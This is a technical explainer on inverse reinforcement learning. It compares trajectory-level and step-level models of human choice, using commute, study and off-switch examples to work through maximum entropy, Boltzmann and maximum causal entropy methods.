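# Inferring Human Preferences from Demonstrations: Trajectory-Level and Step-Level Models

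## How a reward function is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which gives a numerical score to what happens at each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the inverse problem in 1998. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* (Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2023) uses a version of the problem in which an observer starts with measurements of an agent's behaviour over time, plus the agent's sensory inputs where those matter and a model of the environment where one exists. The observer must then determine which reward function the agent is optimising. In this report, the agent is usually a person, called the demonstrator.

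Economists use a similar idea, revealed preference, to infer shoppers' tastes from their purchases. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), work on eliciting preferences typically concerns single decisions, while inverse reinforcement learning deals with long sequences of them. Much of what people do in a sequence is a means to something later, such as taking a slip road to join a motorway.

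### A commute as a decision problem

Take someone driving to work. A state describes the situation at one moment, in this case where the car is and whether the road ahead is jammed. An action is something the driver can do in that state, such as turning onto the motorway. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. Suppose the driver cares only about time, so each minute on the road has a reward of −1.

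The back road always takes 24 minutes. The motorway takes 5 minutes to reach. On four mornings out of five it is clear, and the rest of the drive takes 15 minutes. On the fifth it is jammed, and the driver can either queue for 40 minutes or leave at the next exit and take side streets for 25.

A trajectory is one morning's full sequence of states and actions, from front door to car park. Its return is the sum of its rewards, which is −20 for a clear run on the motorway and −45 for a morning in the queue. In longer problems, researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. For a half-hour drive, γ can be 1.

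A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, for instance "always take the motorway, and always leave it if it jams". The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking it now and then continuing in a specified way. How the driver continues can change which action has the higher Q-value. If the driver will leave a jam at the next exit, choosing the motorway at the front door has a Q-value of −5 − (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 25) = −22, which is better than the back road's −24. If the driver will sit in the queue instead, the motorway's Q-value falls to −5 − (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 40) = −25, and the back road is the better choice.

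The optimal Q-value assumes the best possible choices from then on, and an optimal policy takes only actions with the highest available optimal Q-value. Skalse and Abate (2024) define all these terms formally in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The states, actions, transition probabilities, starting point, reward and discount factor together form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

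### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

An observer who cannot see the driver's reward has a log of the driver's mornings and a map with traffic statistics. In the log, the driver takes the motorway and leaves it when it jams. A reward of −1 per minute explains this, but so does −2 per minute, or a fondness for motorways combined with a hatred of queues. A reward of zero everywhere also explains it, because every behaviour is then optimal.

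Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. More data of the same kind does not remove it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. The rewards that fit are called the "feasible set" in more recent work, and Lazzati and Metelli (2025) start from this set in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*.

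Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention two changes to a reward that never alter the optimal policy. One is a change of scale, such as from −1 to −2 per minute. The other is potential shaping, which gives every state a score and adds the change in that score to each step's reward (with the later score discounted by γ). On the commute, where γ is 1, these additions sum to the car park's score minus the front door's score on every route, so the ranking of routes doesn't change.

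The harmful kind of ambiguity appears when the environment changes. Suppose roadworks add half an hour to the motorway. A driver who dislikes wasted minutes moves to the back road, while one who loves motorways enough stays on the motorway, yet the old log was consistent with either driver. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this for the models of behaviour that most of the field uses. The ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used only in the environment it was learned from, but the reward is not guaranteed to carry over to a new one. This is a problem because much of the reason to learn a reward is to use it in new environments, since copying the driver's actions would be enough for the same roads in the same traffic.

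### Two early answers

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and asked which rewards were consistent with that. For a finite set of states, with rewards that depend only on the state, they found an exact test. Label the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in every state is a₁, write P with an action's label for the table of transition probabilities under that action, and let R be the list of rewards, one per state. The behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

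(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every state. The right-hand part, (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, is the value of each state if the demonstrator carries on as observed. The bracket on the left compares where a₁ leads with where a leads. So the condition requires that no single departure from the observed behaviour leads, on average, somewhere better. Setting R to zero gives 0 ≥ 0, which passes.

The Gradient's 2018 explainer *Learning from humans* describes two preferences that Ng and Russell added to choose among the rewards that pass. They favoured rewards under which the demonstrated action beats the next best by as much as possible, with a cap on the size of the rewards so that the gap could not grow without limit. They also penalised large rewards, which pushes the reward in most states to zero. Both preferences fit into a linear program, a kind of optimisation that computers solve quickly, but Ng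 and Russell offered them only as heuristics. On the commute, the motorway's true advantage is two minutes, and a method that maximises the gap would not necessarily recover such a small difference. Ng and Russell also left open what to do about demonstrators who make mistakes.

Four years later, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) introduced a way to use the idea without identifying the reward. In its example of highway driving, a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane, distance from pedestrians and other considerations. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not think they could specify how much weight each consideration should get. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of a state and w the unknown weights. The expected return of a policy π is then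 w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature.

A learner can therefore match the demonstrator's expected return without knowing the true weights. If the learner's and the demonstrator's commutes both average 22 minutes and six traffic lights, their expected returns are equal under any weights on minutes and lights. If their feature expectations are only within a distance ε of each other, their expected returns differ by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

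To find a matching policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one. In each round, it finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin falls below ε. At least one policy in the collection then comes within ε of the demonstrator on the true reward, whatever that reward is. A mixture of the policies, which picks one at random at the start of each trajectory, can match the demonstrator's feature expectations directly. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

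The researchers tested the method in a driving simulator, on a highway where the learner's car went faster than all the others. One researcher drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced every style at least roughly. The inferred reward function gave collisions a weight of −0.077 in the "nice" style and +0.234 in the "nasty" style, where the aim was to hit as many cars as possible.

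Two of the other driving styles produced the same figure for collisions, 0.06. In one, the demonstrator drove off-road and came back onto the road to hit cars in the right lane. In the other, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The algorithm gave collisions a weight of 0.108 in the first case and 0.009 in the second, so it had used the rest of the driving to distinguish deliberate collisions from indifference to them. This is encouraging, but the theory does not guarantee anything about the weights, and a person chose each final policy by inspection.

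Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that their guarantee covers only performance, and that the algorithm may never recover the demonstrator's reward. Gleave and Toyer note that many different weights generally lead to policies with the same feature expectations. Skalse and Abate observe that how much this matters depends on the purpose. A wrong reward is acceptable to someone building a car if the car still drives well, but not to someone trying to find out what a person wants.

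### The hope of learning human values

Alignment researchers wanted the reward function itself, as Lawrence Chan recounts in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026). Chan joined this work in 2017 as an intern at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. In the early and mid 2010s, the most impressive AI systems were game-players such as AlphaGo, which could maximise a score but could not coherently predict what people would like. Researchers therefore considered a plan, which Chan calls very naive, to infer a reward function representing human values from a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise it.

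People saw problems with the plan at the time, and in 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published one response, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In it, a person and a robot act together to serve the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. The person can then choose actions that inform the robot, and the robot has a reason to let them. This approach still assumes that people know their reward to begin with, and Chan's own project challenged that assumption. Someone who has never tried durian, for example, can't easily predict whether they will like it.

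Neither approach became standard. Chan writes that by 2022 the default was to train a reward model on human preferences, typically judgements of which of two outputs is better, and then to train a neural network against that model with reinforcement learning. Chan calls this a much cruder form of what the earlier papers had proposed, with no person acting alongside the AI and no allowance for people's uncertainty about their own preferences. In Chan's view, the older formalisms were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory.

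In a companion post, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* (2026), Chan is just as frank about the limits of that paper. It proved that a robot that ignores a person's learning can prevent them from ever discovering what they like. It did not show how to use this result in a practical algorithm, and it used no real human data.

Preference data became the most widely used kind of subjective feedback largely because annotators can produce it at scale, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). The survey also argues that demonstrations and written critiques often carry richer information, particularly for personalised or open-ended tasks.

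More recent work on demonstrations uses language models as the learners. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) learn an explicit reward over a small set of features of a model's responses, by training a classifier to tell expert demonstrations from the model's own attempts. This approach is similar to Abbeel and Ng's. The learned reward improved both a base model and one already trained on demonstrations in the usual way.

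### Allowing for mistakes

All of this data comes from people, who make mistakes, and assuming perfect choice makes the inference unreliable when they do. Suppose the log shows the driver taking the motorway on nine mornings and the back road on the tenth, with nothing different about the tenth. An optimal driver would take both roads only if they were exactly tied, so the only rewards that fit the log make the two roads equal. The inferred reward therefore doesn't reflect the driver's nine-to-one preference for the motorway.

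The usual repair is softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann choice. The person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

P(option i) = exp(βvᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βvⱼ)

The rationality parameter β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. If two options are worth 1 and 2, a person with β = 0 picks the better one 50% of the time. At β = 1, the exponentials of the two values are about 2.72 and 7.39, so the person picks the better option 7.39 / 10.11 of the time, or 73%. This share rises to 88% at β = 2 and over 99% at β = 5, and it approaches 100% as β goes to infinity.

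Choice probabilities depend only on differences in value, so at β = 1 options worth 101 and 102 split 27 to 73, just as options worth 1 and 2 do. They also depend on the units of the reward. With β still at 1, the motorway's two-minute advantage means it is chosen on 88% of mornings if the reward is in minutes, but on only 51% if it is in hours. An observer can infer only the product of β and the difference in value from choices, so estimating either one requires assuming the other.

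Under this rule, a mistake counts as weak evidence against the true reward instead of ruling it out. Suppose β = 1 and there are two candidate rewards, the first putting the motorway ahead by 1 and the second putting the back road ahead by 1. Each motorway morning has a probability of 0.73 under the first and 0.27 under the second, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 2.7. Each back-road morning divides them by the same amount. After five motorway mornings and two back-road mornings, the odds in favour of the first have grown by a factor of about 20.

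Softmax is still an assumption about how people choose. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, as Chan points out, a preference, a bias or a mixture of the two can explain any behaviour.

The formula also needs a list of options, and the probabilities depend on what is on the list. Adding a third option worth 1 to the pair above lowers the share of the option worth 2 from 73% to 58%, although nobody's tastes have changed. The list is fairly easy to write down for a purchase in a shop, but for a commute there are two natural candidates. A trajectory-level model lists whole trajectories, which are all the complete drives from front door to car park, and values each by its return. The driver makes one softmax choice among them. A step-level model lists the actions available in the present state and values each by its Q-value, so the driver makes a new softmax choice at every junction.

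On the morning the driver sits in the queue for 40 minutes, a trajectory-level model represents the trip as one poor choice from all the possible drives, while a step-level model represents it as a good choice at the front door and a bad one at the exit.

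## The view that a demonstration is one choice among whole trajectories

The trajectory-level model treats every demonstration as a single decision that is made at the start and then carried out, as when a driver chooses a route before leaving home and then follows it.

The best-known version comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which models the routes of taxi drivers. It derives softmax choice from what an observer may assume about a driver after seeing only some of the driver's behaviour, rather than from a theory of how drivers think.

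### Deriving the model

The starting point was a gap in Abbeel and Ng's method, which gave no rule for choosing among the many mixtures of policies that can match the demonstrator's feature counts.

Suppose the motorway in the commute example is always clear, which removes chance. The driver can take the back road, which takes 24 minutes, or drive 5 minutes to the slip road. From there, the motorway takes 15 minutes and the town streets take 17. The three possible trajectories therefore last 20, 22 and 24 minutes. Suppose also that the only feature is travel time, and that the driver's commutes average 21 minutes.

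A driver who splits mornings evenly between the motorway and the town streets averages 21 minutes, and so does one who takes the motorway three times out of four and the back road otherwise. An average of 21 minutes is no evidence that a driver never uses the back road, as in the first case, or never uses the town streets, as in the second.

Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the observed feature counts. Entropy, −Σ P log P, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The two distributions above have entropies of 1 bit and 0.81 bits. The highest possible entropy for an average of 21 minutes is 1.30 bits, which occurs when the driver takes the motorway on 61.6% of mornings, the town streets on 26.8% and the back road on 11.6%.

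To find this distribution in general, write f(τ) for the feature counts of trajectory τ and f̃ for the observed average. The task is to maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ), subject to Σ P(τ)f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1. The standard technique, Lagrange multipliers, attaches a weight to each constraint: θ for the features and λ for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. At the maximum, every trajectory satisfies

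−log P(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + λ = 0

and solving for P(τ) gives

P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(θ · f(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′.

When θ holds the reward weights, θ · f(τ) is the trajectory's return, so the model is a softmax choice among trajectories, with β absorbed into the weights. Trajectories with equal returns have equal probabilities. On this commute, θ is −0.417 per minute, so every two extra minutes multiply a trajectory's probability by 0.43.

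Gleave and Toyer mention another justification for choosing the distribution with the most entropy. Suppose an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those consistent with the data, and the observer pays a penalty for giving low probability to what happens. The maximum entropy distribution minimizes the observer's expected penalty in this worst case. Like the original argument, this one is about what an observer should assume, so it doesn't depend on whether drivers actually compare routes.

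The result also depends on the features. Even if the log contains no mornings on the back road, the model still gives that road a probability of 11.6%, because its only feature is minutes. To capture the driver's avoidance of the back road, an observer has to add a feature such as miles of country lane.

### Fitting the weights without listing every route

In practice, the observer starts with some weights and adjusts them to make the observed trajectories more probable. The gradient of the average log-likelihood, which gives the direction of the adjustment, is

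f̃ − Σ P(τ)f(τ)

or the observed feature counts minus the counts the model expects. With θ at zero, all three routes are equally likely and the model expects 22 minutes. That is one more than the driver's average, so the gradient is −1 and θ should fall. At θ = −0.2 the model expects about 21.5 minutes, and at −0.417 it expects 21, so the gradient is zero and the search stops. The feature counts then match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about performance applies here too.

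The search can't get stuck on the way. The second derivative of the log-likelihood is minus the variance of the feature counts, which is never positive, so the curve has no lesser peaks. This makes the fit a convex optimisation problem when the reward is linear in the features and actions have certain results. (Chance requires further assumptions.)

The expected counts are hard to compute. A trip with 20 junctions and two turnings at each has over a million trajectories, and each further junction doubles the number. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the trajectories by making two passes over the map.

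The backward pass begins at the destination, which has a total of 1. An action's total is the exponential of its reward multiplied by the total of the state it leads to. A state's total is the sum of its actions' totals. Each state's total is therefore the sum of exp(return) over every way of finishing the trip from there. At the slip road, the motorway's total is exp(−0.417 × 15) = 0.00192 and the town streets' total is 0.00083. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 70% and 30%. At the front door, the same calculation gives 88% for driving to the slip road and 12% for the back road.

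The forward pass starts with a probability of 1 at the front door and carries it along the roads. The slip road receives 0.88, and the motorway receives 70% of that, or 0.62, matching the 61.6% above. Multiplying each stretch of road's probability by its features and summing over all stretches gives the expected counts. The computation grows with the size of the map and the length of the trip, not with the number of routes.

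The published algorithm approximates trips of unlimited length by cutting them off after a large number of steps. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a version that computes the gradient exactly. Neither version helps much when a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes computing the normalizing constant Z as the main computational challenge in such problems, and researchers usually estimate it from a sample of trajectories. The basic derivation is still standard material and appears in the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

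### Other kinds of feedback as choices among trajectories

People reveal what they want in other ways than by demonstrating it. They pick the better of two options, push a robot's arm aside or reach for the off switch. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula can cover all of these. It needs two ingredients. One is the choice set C, the options that the person was choosing from. The other is a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to the trajectory it stands for. The probability that the person picks option c is then

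P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))) over all c′ in C

where r is the total reward of a trajectory. If an option leaves several trajectories open, its expected reward takes the place of r.

| What the person does | Choice set | Trajectory that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | All possible trajectories | Itself |
| Compares two trajectories | The two on display | Itself |
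| Pushes the robot mid-movement | All possible pushes | The robot's trajectory, bent by the push |
| Switches the robot off, or doesn't | Off, or no action | Standing still from then on, or carrying on |
| Gives an instruction | All relevant instructions | Any trajectory that obeys it, with equal probability |

For a demonstration, the formula is the maximum entropy model again, and for a comparison, its denominator has only two terms. A correction must first be converted into a trajectory, because a push lasts only a moment and a reward applies to a whole trajectory. If the robot was following trajectory ξ and the person displaced it by Δq, the grounding function returns ξ + A⁻¹Δq. Multiplying by A⁻¹ spreads the push smoothly over the moments before and after it, leaving the start and end of the movement fixed. Under this model, the person has chosen the resulting trajectory over the ones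 that other pushes would have produced.

A single press of a robot's off switch can reveal a lot about its owner's preferences. Suppose a robot carrying a cup of coffee is about to cross a rug. Stopping it is worth −1 to its owner, while letting it cross is worth −3 if the owner cares about the rug and +1 if not. At β = 1, an owner who cares presses the switch 88% of the time, and one who doesn't presses it 12% of the time, so one press multiplies the odds that the owner cares by 7.4. The robot can infer this only if its model includes the owner's option of not pressing the switch.

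Jeon and colleagues also gave softmax choice a behavioural reading. They modelled a person who satisfices, Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. Such a person's average reward falls short of the best possible by some amount ε. For a given ε, softmax is the distribution with the most entropy, and a larger ε means a smaller β. In the commute example without chance, where each minute has a reward of −1, a driver who loses one minute on average compared with the motorway has a β of 0.417. A driver who loses half a minute has a β of 0.757, and one who loses two minutes is choosing at random. These values come from the earlier calculation, with the reward fixed and β unknown. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the argument as a justification for using softmax across the field. The argument explains what β measures, but the exponential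 shape comes from the entropy assumption, and two real drivers can lose the same minute on average with quite different patterns of mistakes.

Using the same formula for every type of feedback lets a robot combine evidence from them. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply, and each type can have its own β. Jeon and colleagues tried this in simulated grid worlds, where an algorithm asked for demonstrations, comparisons, or whichever of the two would narrow down the reward most, over ten rounds. Demonstrations were more useful early on, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning. The simulated people never made mistakes, so the experiment measured how informative each type of feedback is at its best.

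The weak point of this view is that the robot must guess the choice set. It can observe the push it received but not which pushes the person had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse.

### Do people choose whole courses of action?

Philosophers and psychologists offer some support for the idea that people choose whole trajectories. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously* (2022) draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intentions, in which an intention stores the result of past deliberation. Someone who intends to buy bread has stopped weighing whether to buy it and can start planning tomorrow's sandwich. Intentions are useful largely because people are reluctant to reconsider them.

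Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, looked for something similar in the laboratory. In each of 270 trials, 15 people pressed one of two keys to bring up one of two slot machines, then pressed a key again to try for money. Each first key led to its usual machine 70% of the time and to the other machine 30% of the time. Sometimes a participant won after pressing left and then right, for example, and pressed left again on the next trial but got the other machine. Participants then tended to press right again, as if left-right were a single action, whereas someone choosing one step at a time would look at the new machine before deciding. Models in which people choose between single actions and ready-made sequences fitted the data better than models in which habits work one step at a time.

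In this theory, which *Hierarchical Action Control* sets out more fully, a person values a whole sequence of actions as one unit and then carries it out without further feedback. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* contrasts this explanation of habits with the view that people repeat actions that were rewarded in the past. Either account could explain one of that paper's examples, in which people follow their old route to work when it is under construction.

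A two-key sequence is also much shorter than a commute, and longer plans are easier to abandon. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) reports that users of a self-paced learning platform kept 88.8% of the study bookings they made for the same day, but 73.6% of those made a day ahead. The trajectory-level model is therefore most plausible for short, familiar sequences of actions that people start soon after deciding on them.

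### Preferences about the shape of a course of action

Another argument for the trajectory-level model is that people can have preferences that rewards for single steps can't represent. Suppose a driver prefers to come home by a different road from the one used that morning. There are four possible days: motorway both ways, back road both ways, and the two mixed days. Rewards for single steps can attach a value to each road on the way out and to each road on the way home. But the returns of the two mixed days then add up to the same total as the returns of the two repetitive days, since both sums contain the same four rewards, so the mixed days can't both be better than the repetitive ones. A score for whole trajectories can represent the driver's preference by giving 1 to the mixed days and 0 to the others.

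Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that there are orderings of trajectories, and orderings of policies, that no step-by-step reward can express. One example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid when the state records only the present position. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets matched no reward function. Random tasks may not resemble human ones, but Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, list some familiar human desires that also fit no step-by-step reward, such as keeping a promise or having a life that makes sense as a story.

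Step rewards can express preferences that depend on the past if the state records enough of it. If the state in the evening records which road the driver took in the morning, an ordinary reward for taking a different road works. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the limits Abel and colleagues found apply to rewards defined on the same states as the environment. But adding history to the state requires someone to know in advance which parts of the past matter. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of an agent playing Minecraft with the goal of shearing a sheep to get wool. A single frame may not show whether the agent has done this, so researchers trained a reward model that scores a run of recent frames.

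The freedom to score whole trajectories has drawbacks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible explanation is that the shopper prefers apples. But if any score is allowed, it fits just as well to say that the shopper values exactly this sequence of purchases at 1 and everything else at 0, which is useless for predicting the next shopping trip. This freedom also makes computation harder, because the formula exp(return)/Z works with any score but the backward pass relies on the score being a sum over steps.

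A compromise is to give the reward a small memory. A reward machine has a handful of internal states, moves between them as events happen, and gives rewards that depend on its current state. A machine with separate states for "left by motorway" and "left by back road" could express the driver's taste for variety. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that reward machines can express an either-or ordering of this kind that step rewards cannot. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) presents a method for inferring reward machines from demonstrations, and *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) adds a way to choose queries that could rule out half of the remaining candidates at once. Another approach is to ask people directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level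 and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), a person grades a whole trajectory on a multi-level scale, and the learner assumes the grade depends on known features of the trajectory.

### Repeated mistakes and the choice of a policy

The trajectory-level model has trouble with people who keep making the same mistake. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates this with a person who walks to work by one of three routes. The observer knows that route A has a reward of 4, route B a reward of 5 and route C a reward of 1. The person takes route A four days in a row.

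At β = 1, the softmax probabilities are 72% for B, 27% for A and 1% for C. The model treats each day as an independent draw, so four days on A have a probability of about 0.5%, and the model still predicts B at 72% on the fifth. Treating the whole week as one trajectory doesn't change this, because the week's return is the sum of the daily rewards. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the days remain independent.

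This matters even more when the observer is inferring the rewards. Suppose the observer isn't sure whether A is worth 4 and B is worth 5, or the other way round. In the model, each day on A multiplies the odds that A is worth more by 2.7, so four days multiply them by 55. But if the person picked a route once and then repeated it out of habit, they made only one choice, so the factor should be about 2.7 and the model greatly overstates the evidence for a preference.

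Laidlaw and Dragan's solution keeps the single softmax choice but changes what the person chooses. Instead of a trajectory, the person picks a policy π, with probability

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the policy's expected return. They call this the Boltzmann policy distribution. The observer starts with this distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule as the person acts, so past actions reveal which policy the person has and help to predict future ones.

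For the walker, a policy is a mix of the three routes, such as "A 80% of the time and B 20%". A mix has an expected reward of 4a + 5b + c, where a, b and c are the shares of the three routes. Suppose all mixes are equally likely before accounting for rewards. Weighting each mix by the exponential of its expected reward gives A a probability of 35% on the first day and B 46%. Each day the walker takes A shifts weight towards mixes that favour A, so its probability rises to 52%, 62%, 68% and, on the fifth day, 73%. Laidlaw and Dragan report the same 73%.

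Real tasks have too many policies for this calculation, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to approximate the distribution. The network receives the current state and a list of random numbers, and each list produces a different policy. They tested it on recordings of people playing three kitchen layouts of Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The reward was known, and the task was to predict each player's next action from the game so far.

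The ordinary softmax model did no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The policy distribution predicted players nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other human players, although it started each game without any human data and each game lasted only about three minutes. It predicted better when set to favour consistent policies than when set to allow more randomness, which supports the idea that people repeat themselves.

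Part of the gap arose because most of the players' actions were "stay", or doing nothing, and a model can score well just by predicting this often. A model that learned each player's regularities during the game, but had no information about the reward, at first seemed to rival the policy distribution. Once Laidlaw and Dragan removed the "stay" actions, that model predicted poorly and the ordinary softmax model improved. The policy distribution still outperformed both, so using the reward and allowing for consistency each improved prediction.

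Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to play alongside a simulated person. Partners trained with a person drawn from the policy distribution did better in all three kitchens than partners trained with a person who made ordinary softmax choices. Giving the partners a memory of the person's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising if the main advantage comes from adapting to the person's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect this is because partners with memory were hard to train.

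None of these experiments involved inferring a reward. Laidlaw and Dragan expect that a model that predicts people better will also be better for inferring their preferences, but they left that to future work. Inference would be harder than prediction because an observer who doesn't know the rewards has two explanations for the walker's four days on route A. The walker may be stuck in a habit, or may like something about the route that the observer's features leave out.

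## The view that a demonstration is a series of choices by a forward-looking agent

In the step-level model, the driver makes a new softmax choice at every junction instead of settling on a whole trajectory before starting. The driver still looks ahead, because each choice depends on Q-values.

The probability of a demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its actions. If the person took action a₁ in state s₁, then a₂ in s₂, and so on for T steps, it is

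π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(a_T | s_T)

where π is the policy that a candidate reward implies. In an environment with chance, the full probability also includes the chance of each new state. Those factors are the same for every candidate reward, so they cancel when an observer compares two of them.

Suppose a student can study, for a reward of −1, or not study, which gives a reward of 0 and ends the task. After studying, the student can take an exam for a reward of 3 or skip it for 0. At β = 1, a student who considered only the immediate reward would study 27% of the time. A forward-looking student also counts the exam, but its value depends on what the student expects to do on exam day.

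### Three expectations about the future

On exam day there are no later steps to consider, so the student makes a softmax choice between values of 3 and 0 and sits the exam 95.3% of the time. There are three common ways to assign a value to this choice in advance.

Under the optimal-continuation rule, the student expects to make the best choice on exam day and ignores the 4.7% chance of skipping the exam. Reaching the exam is therefore worth 3 and studying has a Q-value of 2, so the student studies 88.1% of the time. Skalse and Abate describe this rule, maximum causal entropy and perfect optimality as the most common models of behaviour in the field.

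Under the anticipated-noise rule, the student takes that 4.7% into account, so reaching the exam is worth only 0.953 × 3 = 2.858. The Q-value of studying falls to 1.858, and the student studies 86.5% of the time. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes both rules and uses the anticipated-noise rule in its model.

The maximum causal entropy rule uses three equations, shown here for β = 1 and no discounting:

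V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summed over the actions a

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)]

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Here V(s) is the value of a state, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Reaching the exam is worth log(e³ + e⁰) = 3.049, which is more than the exam itself, because this demonstrator receives a bonus for randomness in each action. The bonus equals the entropy of the choice, which is 0.191 in natural logarithms for a split of 95.3% to 4.7%. Adding it to the expected reward of 2.858 gives 3.049. The Q-value of studying is 2.049, and the student studies 88.6% of the time.

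| Rule | Value of reaching the exam (β = 1) | Chance of studying (β = 1) | Chance of studying (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal continuation | 3 | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| Anticipated noise | 2.858 | 86.5% | 67.4% |
| Maximum causal entropy | 3.049 | 88.6% | 76.9% |

The differences are small at β = 1 and grow as choices become noisier. As β rises, all three rules approach optimal behaviour.

These rules also lead to different inferences from the same data. Suppose 88.6% of a class study, and 95.3% of those who study sit the exam. If not studying and skipping the exam are both worth 0, an observer using any of the rules at β = 1 infers that sitting the exam is worth 3. But the inferred worth of studying itself is −1 under maximum causal entropy, −0.95 under optimal continuation and −0.81 under anticipated noise.

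A further difficulty with the anticipated-noise rule is that it can have more than one solution when people can return to the same state. Its Q-values depend on the person's future choice probabilities, which depend in turn on the Q-values. Expecting to choose well later can make it more attractive to return to the same choice, so more than one set of expectations can be self-consistent. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2017) describes a task with a single decision between two actions in which two different sets of Q-values satisfy the rule at the same β. When Asadi and Littman ran a standard learning algorithm on the task, its estimates moved between the two solutions and never converged. Cundy and Filan acknowledge the problem but noticed no trouble from it in practice.

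Maximum causal entropy doesn't have this problem when there is discounting. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the method's update is then a contraction. Each application brings any two guesses at the values closer together, so there is only one solution. Asadi and Littman's proposed replacement uses almost the same formula, but averages the exponentials instead of summing them.

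### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) bases its method on the optimal-continuation rule. It assumes that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward, rather than exploring, and follows a policy that doesn't change with time or past events. Because the policy doesn't change, the observer can multiply the probabilities of separate actions. In each state, an action's probability is proportional to exp(βQ*), where Q* is the action's optimal Q-value.

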